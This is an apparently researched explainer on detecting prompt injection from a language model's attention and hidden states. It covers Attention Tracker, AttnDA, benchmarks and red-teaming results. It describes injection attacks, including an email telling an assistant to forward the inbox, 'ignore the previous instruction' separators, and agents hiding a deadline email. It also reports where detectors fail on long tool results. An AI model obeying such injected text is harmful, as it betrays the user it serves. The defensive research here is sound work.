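# Detecting prompt injection from a model's attention and intent, and what false alarms and latency cost

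## What prompt injection is and what a detector decides

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, such as a chatbot or AI assistant. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the intended one. For example, suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize a new message. The message looks like a supplier's newsletter, but its last paragraph contains an instruction for any AI assistant processing it to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The attack succeeds only if the assistant calls its email tool and forwards the inbox.

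The request for a summary is the user task, and the order to forward the inbox is the injected instruction. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. An application has an instruction $I_t$ and data $D$ for a target task $t$. The attacker adds to or changes $D$ using a separator $S$ (such as a phrase telling the model to ignore what came before) and an injected instruction $I_j$. The application then carries out task $j$ instead of $t$.

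"Instead of" is a little too narrow for an assistant with tools, which can follow the injected instruction as well as the user's. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a test scenario close to the inbox example. A user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The answer looks normal, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

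Both of these email attacks are indirect because the injected instruction arrives in data that the model retrieves, such as an email, a webpage or a file. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to act on someone's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks through tools and outside content worked more often than direct attacks, which seldom worked, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

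In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined webpages that a browser agent in real use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They found 58,036 pages with an instruction meant to pull an agent away from its task. That was 5.3% of the pages they checked, but they checked only pages that a classifier and a set of text patterns had already flagged as suspicious, so the share among all pages the agent read must be far lower.

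### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the email assistant acts, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into one sequence of tokens. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) identifies the root of the problem as the model's inability to reliably tell instructions from data within that sequence.

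Applications do add markers that show where the user's turn ends and a tool's output begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned in training to treat the text after them differently. A database can take a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that it never runs the name as a command, but a language model has no equivalent separation. The same layers process everything, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, and no hard boundary in the architecture stops the model from treating the email's text as instructions.

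### Attention, hidden states and prefill

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at every layer each token has a hidden state, a vector of often several thousand numbers that represents the token. The vector starts as a fixed entry for the token and picks up information from the surrounding text as it passes through the layers. By the upper layers, the hidden state for "it" in "forward it" may hold information about what "it" refers to.

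Attention heads move that information between tokens. Each layer has a number of heads, and each head decides how much a token draws on itself and on every token before it. The head first gives each of those tokens a raw relevance score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For the last token of the input, the weight on token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$ is

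$$\alpha_i^{l,h} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the head's raw score for token $i$. With just three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A head's attention weights have a fixed total, so putting more weight on the email leaves less for everything else, including the user's request. Attention Tracker, a detector from IBM Research and National Taiwan University, relies on that trade-off. The weights show where a head draws information from, but not what that information is or what later layers do with it.

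Researchers focus on the last input token for two reasons. First, the model computes its first output token from the final hidden state at that position, so attention there has the most direct influence on the answer, as Hung and colleagues note. Second, each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token can draw on the whole input. If the user's request comes before the email, the request's hidden states contain nothing about the email, and only the hidden states of the injected instruction and the tokens after it can contain information about the attack.

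A language model processes its whole input before writing the first output token, a step called prefill. It then generates one token at a time, adding each to the input for the next. The email assistant goes through this process more than once. It first processes the request and writes a call to the tool that fetches the email. When the tool returns the email, the model processes the conversation, including the email, before writing anything more.

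An early detector can raise an alarm during that second prefill, so the application can stop before the model writes the order to forward the inbox. A detector that needs tokens from the response runs later, and Gupta and Tembey consider it suitable only for monitoring or delayed intervention. Both kinds need access to the model's internals, such as attention weights and hidden states. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has that access, but a customer who sends text to a commercial model over the internet usually does not.

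### Present, registered or followed

Whether a detector caught the attack depends on which of three questions it was built to answer: whether the email contains an injected instruction, whether the model's internal state carries a sign that something is wrong, or whether the model will follow the instruction.

An injected instruction can be hard to identify from the text alone, because ordinary emails are full of instructions ("please reply by Friday", "forward this to Anna") and people who write about security often quote attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub for 3,721 typical injection phrases. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many were plain English that happened to match, and others were vulnerability reports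 or tests of injection detectors.

Whether an instruction is an attack also depends on who wrote it. A project can configure its own AI agent by telling it to skip an issue, but an outsider could use nearly identical wording to attack the same agent by telling it to skip a security check. A detector that receives only the text, without information about who wrote it or whose agent will process it, cannot always distinguish the two.

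A model may also register an injection and follow it anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 agent turns from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In each turn, an injection was present and a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, the model never discussed the risk.

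Chen and colleagues found a similar gap across fifteen models. They gave each model the same attacked pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once assigning an ordinary task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it also flagged the same page when asked to check it. Models differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 5 both flagging and following the injection on 19.74% of pages and GPT-5.5 on 1.97%. Because the two tests were separate runs, they show that a model can detect an injection when asked, but not that it detected the injection while doing the task.

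The inbox is forwarded only if the model follows the injected instruction. A detector that runs before generation has to predict whether it will. IntentGuard runs slightly later, because it extracts the list of instructions the model intends to follow from the reasoning the model generates. What counts as a mistake also depends on whether the detector is meant to flag every injected instruction or only those the model will follow. Suppose the email contains an order to forward the inbox, but the model would have ignored it. A mail provider that wants to quarantine hostile messages would still want the alarm. For a user who only wanted a summary, the same alarm may block a task that would have gone fine.

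### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which the detector starts to flag. Here are invented counts from a test on 1,000 emails at one threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with an injected instruction | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless emails | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks it misses, the remaining 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. A lower threshold moves emails into the "flagged" column in both rows, so the detector catches more attacks and raises more false alarms.

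To measure a detector's performance independently of its threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless emails score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible attack-email pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

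A single AUROC may not show which of the three questions a detector answers well. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tested adapted versions of five internal-state methods on the same attacks and the same 1,000 harmless inputs. On the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 overall and PIShield, a hidden-state probe, scored 0.793, so overall AUROC barely distinguishes them.

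The results are very different when the attacks are split by outcome. Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 0.949 on attacks that the model followed and 0.691 on attacks that failed, while PIShield reached 0.637 and 0.898. The same reversal appeared on a Gemma model. Two mid-sized models and one prompt format are weak evidence for ranking the methods, particularly since adapting them may have changed how well each one works. But the results do suggest that an overall AUROC is an incomplete description of a detector's performance.

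Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks after which the model does what the attacker asked. If the assistant in the invented test has no detector and forwards the inbox for 30 of the 200 hostile emails, its ASR is 15%. The table doesn't show how many of those 30 are among the 20 that the detector missed. The residual ASR, the share of attacks that both pass the detector and succeed, could therefore be anywhere from 0 (if none of the 20 succeed) to 10% (if all 20 do).

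Published attack success rates (ASRs) also depend on what counts as a success and how many tries the attacker gets. Dziemian and colleagues report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack normally counted only if it produced the harmful action and left no sign of it in the final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low rates per attempt offer limited protection when attempts are easy to repeat, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model fell to at least one attack. However, contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers rarely can, and the organisers treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

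Newer models resist prompt injection better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results for its next model, Opus 5.5, on every injection test in the card.

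It is too early to call prompt injection solved. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from real webpages unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. An attacker that adapted to its target and had up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and on more than 95% against two of the other six agents.

### The test sets

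Six public test sets come up repeatedly in work on these detectors. Two, deepset and Open-Prompt-Injection, consist of single-exchange prompts, and the other four involve assistants or agents.

- deepset, from the German software company of that name, is a collection of short prompts with labels that mark each one as an injection or harmless.
- Open-Prompt-Injection combines an ordinary language task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with an injected task that competes with it.
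- AgentDojo is a test environment in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while tool results carry injections.
- InjecAgent tests agents that call tools and sorts the attacks by the type of harm they aim at.
- LLMail-Inject comes from a public challenge in which contestants wrote emails to attack a simulated email assistant, which makes it the closest match to the inbox example.
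- Mind2Web contains everyday tasks on real websites; its makers built it to test how capable web agents are, so researchers who use it for security have to add the injections themselves.

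## How Attention Tracker scores a prompt

Attention Tracker scores a prompt by how strongly a few attention heads attend to the user task just before the model answers. It flags the prompt if those heads attend too little to the task. Hung and colleagues released the method in 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### The distraction effect

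The method grew out of an observation about Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. Hung and colleagues gave the model clean and attacked prompts from Open-Prompt-Injection. For each head, they added up the attention weights from the last input token to the tokens of the user task $I$:

$$Attn^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

If the task has four tokens and a head gives them weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the weights sum to 0.50. Half of that head's attention goes to the task, and the other half goes to the data and the markers around both.

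Certain heads had high sums on clean prompts and much lower sums on attacked prompts. A token-by-token view showed that their attention had moved to the injected instruction, a shift that Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect. In one of their examples, the user task is to correct the grammar of a text, and the injected instruction is to decide whether a message is spam. The heads attend to the grammar task when the text is clean, but much of that attention moves to the spam instruction when the text contains the injection.

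Attack types that succeeded more often also shifted more attention away from the user task. The team measured this by adding up the attention to the user task across all heads for several types of attack, ranging from an injected instruction with no separator to a combination of separators. However, this is a correlation across a handful of attack types, and the more elaborate types also add more text to the prompt.

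Gupta and Tembey tested the link between distraction and attack success more finely by splitting their attacks by outcome, and found that it also appears in models from 2026. Their version of the score is one minus the focus on the user task, so higher values are more suspicious. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score averaged 0.808 for attacks that the model followed and 0.475 for attacks that failed. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the averages were 0.771 and 0.522.

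It is unclear whether the distraction effect is a reason why models follow injected instructions or just a side effect of following them. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 were strengthened versions of attacks that had failed at first, so the successful and failed attacks also differ in wording and length. Gupta and Tembey say that these differences may explain part of the gap, and they leave causal experiments to future work. Such an experiment could test whether pushing the heads' attention back to the user task makes the model ignore the injection.

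A side effect can be good enough for detection if it is reliable. But because this one is linked to the attack's success, an injected instruction that barely affects the model may get a harmless-looking score.

### Choosing the heads

Many of a model's heads show little or no distraction effect, so Attention Tracker first selects the ones that show it clearly. It does this once per model, using a small artificial dataset.

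Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences as clean data. They made the attacked data by appending a plain "ignore" attack to each sentence, which tells the model to ignore the previous instruction and say a certain word. The user task tells the model to say a different word. The model processes all 60 inputs, and for each head the method records $Attn^{l,h}(I)$, the attention from the last token to the user task.

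Each head now has 30 clean values and 30 attacked values. The method computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of how much the values vary) of each group, and gives the head a selection score:

$$score^{l,h} = (\mu_{clean} - k\,\sigma_{clean}) - (\mu_{attack} + k\,\sigma_{attack})$$

The method keeps the head if the result is above 0. The constant $k$ sets how strict the rule is. Hung and colleagues use $k = 4$, so the clean mean minus four of its standard deviations must exceed the attacked mean plus four of its own.

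Suppose a head's attention to the user task averages 0.60 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its selection score is

$$(0.60 - 4 \times 0.03) - (0.20 + 4 \times 0.05) = 0.48 - 0.40 = 0.08$$

so the method keeps it. If the clean standard deviation were 0.06, the score would be 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04, and the method would drop the head. The average fall in attention is the same in both cases, but the second head varies too much on clean inputs.

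Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, rearrange the rule in a way that makes this easier to see. A head qualifies if

$$\frac{\mu_{clean} - \mu_{attack}}{\sigma_{clean} + \sigma_{attack}} > k$$

The first head's ratio is 0.40/0.08, or 5, and the second's is 0.40/0.11, or about 3.6. A head with a small fall can also qualify if it varies little enough. For example, with means of 0.12 and 0.06 and standard deviations of 0.005 each, the ratio is 6.

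The rule selects only heads whose attention to the user task falls during an attack. A head whose attention to the task consistently rises during an attack could also help detect injections, but the method discards it because its selection score is negative. Kawasaki and Lee tested the effect of this by fitting a classifier that gives every head of Qwen2-1.5B its own weight. On deepset, heads whose attention rose held only 1.3% of the total squared weight, so Attention Tracker loses little there by discarding them. The loss is larger in some agent tasks.

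The selection keeps only a few heads. The public demo of Attention Tracker lists four of the 336 heads in Qwen2-1.5B, all in the middle and upper-middle layers. This roughly matches the five models that Hung and colleagues studied, where most of the selected heads were in the first few layers or the middle ones. Gupta and Tembey applied the same rule with $k = 4$ and got 19 heads on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

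### From the heads to a decision

Once the heads are known, scoring a new prompt takes little arithmetic. The focus score is the average attention to the user task over the set $H$ of selected heads:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} Attn^{l,h}(I)$$

The detector rejects the input if the focus score is below a threshold $t$. Suppose an email assistant runs on a model with three selected heads, and the user asks for a summary of a message. The numbers below are invented.

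| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Focus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean email | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Email with an injected instruction | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the clean email passes and the detector flags the other one before the assistant writes anything.

As Kawasaki and Lee point out, the average gives all selected heads equal weight, regardless of how well each head separated clean inputs from attacked ones during selection or how large its values usually are. Suppose another attack lowers head A to 0.40 and head C to 0.31 but leaves head B at 0.55. The focus score is then 0.42, and the email passes, even if head A was by far the most reliable of the three.

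### The formula in the public code

The demo of Attention Tracker doesn't use the formula in the paper. Its code, which the account johnson906 posted as *create app*, divides each head's attention to the user task by its attention to the task and the data $D$ together:

$$FS^{l,h} = \frac{Attn^{l,h}(I)}{Attn^{l,h}(I) + Attn^{l,h}(D)}$$

The demo page lists Kuo-Han Hung, the paper's first author, as its developer. Kawasaki and Lee also note the mismatch between the paper and the implementation and use the version in the code, as do Gupta and Tembey.

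The two formulas can disagree because a head also attends to tokens that belong to neither part, such as the markers that show where the user's turn begins. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the task, 0.10 to the data and 0.60 to such markers, the paper's formula gives 0.30 and the code's formula gives 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If an attack then shifts 0.40 from the markers to the data, raising the data's share to 0.50, the paper's formula still gives 0.30, but the code's formula drops to 0.30/0.80, or 0.375.

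The ratio also makes the threshold easier to interpret, because a score of 0.5, the demo's default threshold, means that a head divides its attention equally between the task and the data. The paper's score has no such midpoint, because the share of attention that goes to the markers can vary between heads and models. A detector built from the paper alone will differ from the one later studies tested, and a threshold from one version will not carry over to the other.

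Both formulas require identifying exactly which tokens belong to the task and which to the data. Kawasaki and Lee found that the original code did this slightly wrong. For four of the five models that Hung and colleagues tested (all but Qwen2), the code added a second start-of-text token, which shifted every later token by one position. For all five models, it also counted the task and the data as one token longer than they were.

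Kawasaki and Lee fixed both errors and repeated the deepset test. The average AUROC over the five models was 0.97, close to the original result, but Llama-3-8B reached only 0.92, compared with the 0.99 Hung and colleagues had reported. The bug may have caused that gap, but Kawasaki and Lee didn't run the old and new code side by side, so other differences between the two implementations could also explain it.

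### The original results

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five open-weight models: Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All date from 2024 or earlier and, at 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, are far smaller than today's leading models.

Open-Prompt-Injection supplied 2,000 test queries built from five language tasks, including grammar correction and spam detection, and four types of attack. The team also used the test set of deepset. They compared Attention Tracker with four other detectors:

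- Prompt-Guard, from Meta, and a detector from the security company Protect AI are small text classifiers that their makers trained on large collections of prompt injections. They read only the text, so their results don't depend on the model under attack.
- LLM-based detection asks the model itself whether a text is safe to process and uses the probability that it answers "no" as the score.
- Known-answer detection tells the model to repeat a certain word and ignore the text that follows. If the model is unlikely to repeat the word, the text has probably taken over.

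The table gives the AUROC of each detector, as a range over the five models where the result depends on the model.

| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI detector | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| LLM-based | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Known-answer | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

Attention Tracker was the only detector that did well on both datasets. Each trained classifier did well on one and much worse on the other. On Open-Prompt-Injection, known-answer detection scored 0.99 with Mistral-7B but 0.27 with Gemma-2-9B, so with Gemma it usually ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than attacks. Attention Tracker's results were also steady across model sizes. With the smallest model, it scored 1.00 and 0.98 on the two datasets, while LLM-based detection did no better than guessing.

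These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, because LLM-based detection relies on the model's judgement and the models tested here were small. With Llama-3-8B, it already reached 0.92 on deepset. The question was also crudely worded, telling the model that any text containing instructions is unsafe.

A near-perfect AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will work across tasks, because the reported figures are averages over combinations of user task and injected task. Suppose grammar prompts score 0.70 when clean and 0.50 when attacked, while spam prompts score 0.45 and 0.20. Each combination has an AUROC of 1.00, but no single threshold works for both, because attacked grammar prompts score higher than clean spam prompts. The original experiments don't include a false positive rate at a fixed threshold, so they don't show how often this happens.

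### The stand-in instruction

The deepset result also depends on a stand-in instruction, because Attention Tracker measures attention to the user task and deepset consists of single prompts without a separate task. Hung and colleagues put the same instruction, "Say xxxxxx", in front of every prompt and measured how much attention stayed on it.

Attention Tracker tested 14 stand-ins with the smallest Qwen2 model it used, and AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979. "Say xxxxxx" scored highest, and it was also used for the main results and to select the heads. This choice somewhat favours the method, although most of the others also scored above 0.93.

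The stand-in doesn't have to be an instruction. The sentence "today is tuesday" gave 0.965 and the meaningless string "asfdsasd" gave 0.967, while the real request "Tell me a joke" gave 0.919. A meaningless string gives the model no task that could conflict with the injection, so in this test the detector probably responds to how strongly a prompt reads as an order to the model, not to a conflict between tasks.

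Using a stand-in instruction such as "Say xxxxxx" works if harmless prompts are mostly questions and attacks are mostly orders. In the demo's examples, a typical harmless message is a question about where Berlin is, and a typical attack is an order to forget everything and write an essay. But many harmless messages are orders too. A request for an essay about Berlin has nothing to do with "Say xxxxxx", so the detector may well give it a low focus score. An application that can supply the real user task avoids this problem, because the user's order then counts as the task and only the retrieved data can distract from it.

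### How many heads, and how long an input

Hung and colleagues tested different values of $k$ with Llama-3-8B on deepset. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages they report and the model's total of 1,024 heads.

| Selection | Share of heads | Approximate number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 0 | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| k = 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
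| k = 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Selecting heads matters because averaging over all of them buries the signal in noise. About 22 heads do as well as three, and an operator might prefer the larger group because an average over three can change a lot if one head behaves differently on new data. Narrowing the selection to a single head lowers the result to 0.869. The test covers one model and uses the same dataset as the main results, so it is not independent evidence that $k = 4$ is the right choice elsewhere.

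In the row for $k = 0$, the rule keeps every head whose average attention to the user task fell at all under attack, which was 83.5% of heads. Some of that fall may be unrelated to distraction, because the attacked inputs are longer than the clean ones and extra tokens tend to leave less attention for the task.

The same effect could make any long document look like an attack. If a head spread its attention evenly, a user task of 20 tokens would receive 20% of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 2% in a prompt of 1,000. Hung and colleagues checked for this by giving Llama-3-8B the same instruction with data of different lengths, with and without an attack. The focus score fell as the data grew, but only slightly compared with the increase in length. The selected heads evidently don't spread their attention evenly, and they still attend to the user task in long prompts.

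The test supports the method for the fairly short inputs in these datasets, but it is weaker evidence for long ones, because even a slow decline in the focus score with length can eventually push clean inputs below a fixed threshold. *AttnTrace* (2025), a paper on tracing output back to the texts that caused it, reports that the best threshold for Attention Tracker changes with context length. Its comparison therefore uses a validation set to choose the threshold, and flags a whole context if any chunk has a low focus score. The detector's accuracy is much less consistent on tool results in agents, which are often long and highly structured.

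### "Training-free" and "no extra inference"

Hung and colleagues describe Attention Tracker as training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee object to the term because the method learns from labelled examples. It uses the labels on the 60 artificial inputs, clean or attacked, to decide which heads count. It doesn't change the model's weights, fit a classifier or use an existing collection of prompt injections. The operator has to repeat the head selection for every new model and needs some labelled data to set a sensible threshold.

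Hung and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the heads with the largest differences between clean and attacked inputs were largely the same on their artificial data, deepset and Open-Prompt-Injection. This suggests that the choice of examples used to select the heads matters little, and it explains how heads chosen with a single crude attack can detect other kinds.

Kawasaki and Lee's results suggest the overlap is only partial. They compared the weights their classifier learned for the heads of Qwen2-1.5B from different datasets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the artificial data and deepset was 0.53, while two random resamples of the same dataset reached at least 0.96. These figures cover all 336 heads, so the few most important ones could still match. In a more direct test, they selected Attention Tracker's heads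 using training examples from deepset instead of the artificial sentences. AUROC on the deepset test set rose from 0.92 to 0.98 for Llama-3-8B but barely changed for the other four models, so the artificial data was good enough for those four.

The claim that the detector needs no extra inference depends on the application. The model computes attention weights during prefill anyway. If the prompt already contains the real user task and the data, the detector only has to average the weights of a few heads, and the model can then answer without processing the prompt again.

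The demo, by contrast, has no real task to measure, so it first runs the model on the stand-in "Say xxxxxx" together with the user's message and generates a single token. If the focus score is above the threshold, the demo runs the model again with an ordinary chatbot instruction to produce the reply. Every harmless message therefore goes through prefill twice, as it would in any application that uses a stand-in.

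Even with a single pass, the attention weights are not always easy to obtain. The fast attention code that most systems use never stores the full table of weights, so both the demo and Gupta and Tembey had to use eager attention, a slower standard version that needs more memory. Some newer models also have fewer weights to read. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses full attention in only every fourth layer, so the method can search for heads in just ten layers.

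Hung and colleagues list the need for access to the model's internals as a limitation, and suggest that developers of closed models could give users summary figures such as the focus score. Users would then get one number per prompt without seeing the weights, but would still have to tell the developer which part of the prompt is the user task.

A customer could also run Attention Tracker on a small open model and pass only the approved prompts to the closed one. Attention Tracker had good results with Qwen2-1.5B, and the additional pass through such a small model would take fairly little compute. But the focus score would measure how the prompt affects the small model rather than the model that is about to act, so the detector would lose what sets it apart from a text classifier. It may flag an injected instruction that distracts Qwen2-1.5B but wouldn't affect a much stronger model, or miss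 one that works on the stronger model but is too subtle or complicated to distract the small one.

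## How attention-based detection holds up in agents

Attention Tracker got its near-perfect results on short prompts, where an injected instruction makes up much of the text. It often makes up far less of an agent's input. When a banking assistant looks up recent payments, for example, the tool may return a long list of account numbers, dates and amounts, with the injected instruction in the description of a single payment. Kawasaki and Lee, from the AI security company HiddenLayer and Oregon State University, were the first to test Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, and found that it did little better than guessing.

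They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues and the same kind of artificial sentences to select the heads. In AgentDojo, they scored the step where the agent processes the tool result that contains the injection. They treated the user's request as the task and the tool result as the data.

The average AUROC over the five models was 0.97 on deepset, 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.57 on AgentDojo. Gemma-2-9B reached 0.83 on AgentDojo, but the other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.59. With Qwen2-1.5B, which scored 0.39, the detector rated a random harmless tool result as more suspicious than a random attacked one about 61% of the time.

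The good result on LLMail-Inject suggests that the form of the data matters more than whether the model is an agent. The attacks in LLMail-Inject target an email assistant but arrive as ordinary email text, and Kawasaki and Lee group it with deepset as a mostly single-turn task.

### Why the scores overlap

A threshold on the focus score works only if attacked inputs score lower than clean ones. Kawasaki and Lee plotted Llama-3-8B's scores against input length and found that attacked inputs clearly scored lower on deepset. But the AgentDojo inputs were much longer, and the scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

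The scores of clean and attacked tool results probably overlap because tool results differ greatly from one another, while the injection is only a small part of each. Length alone doesn't explain the overlap, since a longer tool result should lower the score with or without an attack. Suppose clean tool results score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.60, depending on their length and structure, and an injection lowers each score by 0.05. A score of 0.40 could then come from either a clean result or an attacked one, even though every injection lowers the score. Kawasaki and Lee didn't vary length and structure separately, so it is unclear which hurts detection more.

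Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose attention to the user task falls during an attack. This rule does little harm on deepset or LLMail-Inject. On AgentDojo, however, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B (about 140 of 336) put a larger share of their attention on the user task when the tool result contained an attack, and the rule discards all of them.

The 41.7% is a rough figure for one small model. Kawasaki and Lee refitted the weights on random resamples of the training data and found that about a quarter of the heads didn't keep a stable direction, so they don't interpret individual heads. But the group as a whole does carry information, since it held 27.1% of the total squared weight in a classifier trained on AgentDojo, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets.

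### Weighting every head

Kawasaki and Lee propose a replacement called AttnDA, which uses all the attention heads and learns a weight for each. It starts from the same focus scores as Attention Tracker's public code and combines them with Fisher's linear discriminant, a 1936 statistical method for separating two groups.

For head $i$, let $d_i = \mu_{attack,i} - \mu_{clean,i}$ be the difference between its average scores on attacked and clean inputs, and let $v_i = \sigma^2_{clean,i} + \sigma^2_{attack,i}$ be the sum of its variances in the two groups. The method looks for weights $w_i$ that push the two groups' combined scores far apart while keeping each group tightly clustered. If the heads vary independently, it maximizes

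$$J(w) = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 v_i}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' average combined scores, and the denominator is the sum of the variances of those scores. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero shows that $w_i v_i$ must be proportional to $d_i$. Since only the relative sizes of the weights matter, the solution is

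$$w_i = \frac{\mu_{attack,i} - \mu_{clean,i}}{\sigma^2_{clean,i} + \sigma^2_{attack,i}}$$

AttnDA adds a small constant to the denominator so that a head with almost no variance doesn't get an enormous weight. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total is above a threshold.

Three invented heads show the difference from Attention Tracker. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the AttnDA weights leave out the small constant.

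| Head | Clean mean | Attacked mean | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.05) | kept | −118 |
| B | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.05) | dropped | −66 |
| C | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.40 (0.05) | dropped | +20 |

A negative weight means that more attention to the user task makes the input look less suspicious. Head B is noisier than head A, so Attention Tracker drops it, whereas AttnDA gives it just over half of head A's weight. Attention in head C moves in the opposite direction, so AttnDA gives it a weight with the opposite sign. Both methods need each head's mean and variance on clean and attacked training inputs.

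### Results with and without matching training data

Kawasaki and Lee trained both detectors first on the artificial sentences and then on a separate part of each test set. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, artificial data | AttnDA, artificial data | Attention Tracker, matching data | AttnDA, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
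| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker's weak results on InjecAgent came mainly from the examples used to select its heads. With matching data, it did as well as AttnDA. On AgentDojo, matching data raised its score only from 0.57 to 0.62, while AttnDA reached 0.94. The attention weights in AgentDojo therefore contain a usable signal, but averaging over a few selected heads doesn't capture it.

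Attention Tracker still did better than AttnDA on deepset and LLMail-Inject with either kind of training data. A few heads already separate clean from attacked inputs in these datasets, so the many extra heads in AttnDA may mostly add noise.

An operator may not know what future attacks will look like, so Kawasaki and Lee also trained on one dataset and tested on another. Over the 12 possible pairs, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. AttnDA did better in nine pairs, tied in one and did worse in two. But when AgentDojo was the test set, AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65, whichever of the other three datasets it was trained on.

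The learned weights help explain this. For Qwen2-1.5B, the weights learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from each of the other datasets, compared with 0.80 between weights from two resamples of AgentDojo. The useful heads in AgentDojo appear to be largely different from those in the other datasets, so more examples of short attacks would probably not help much.

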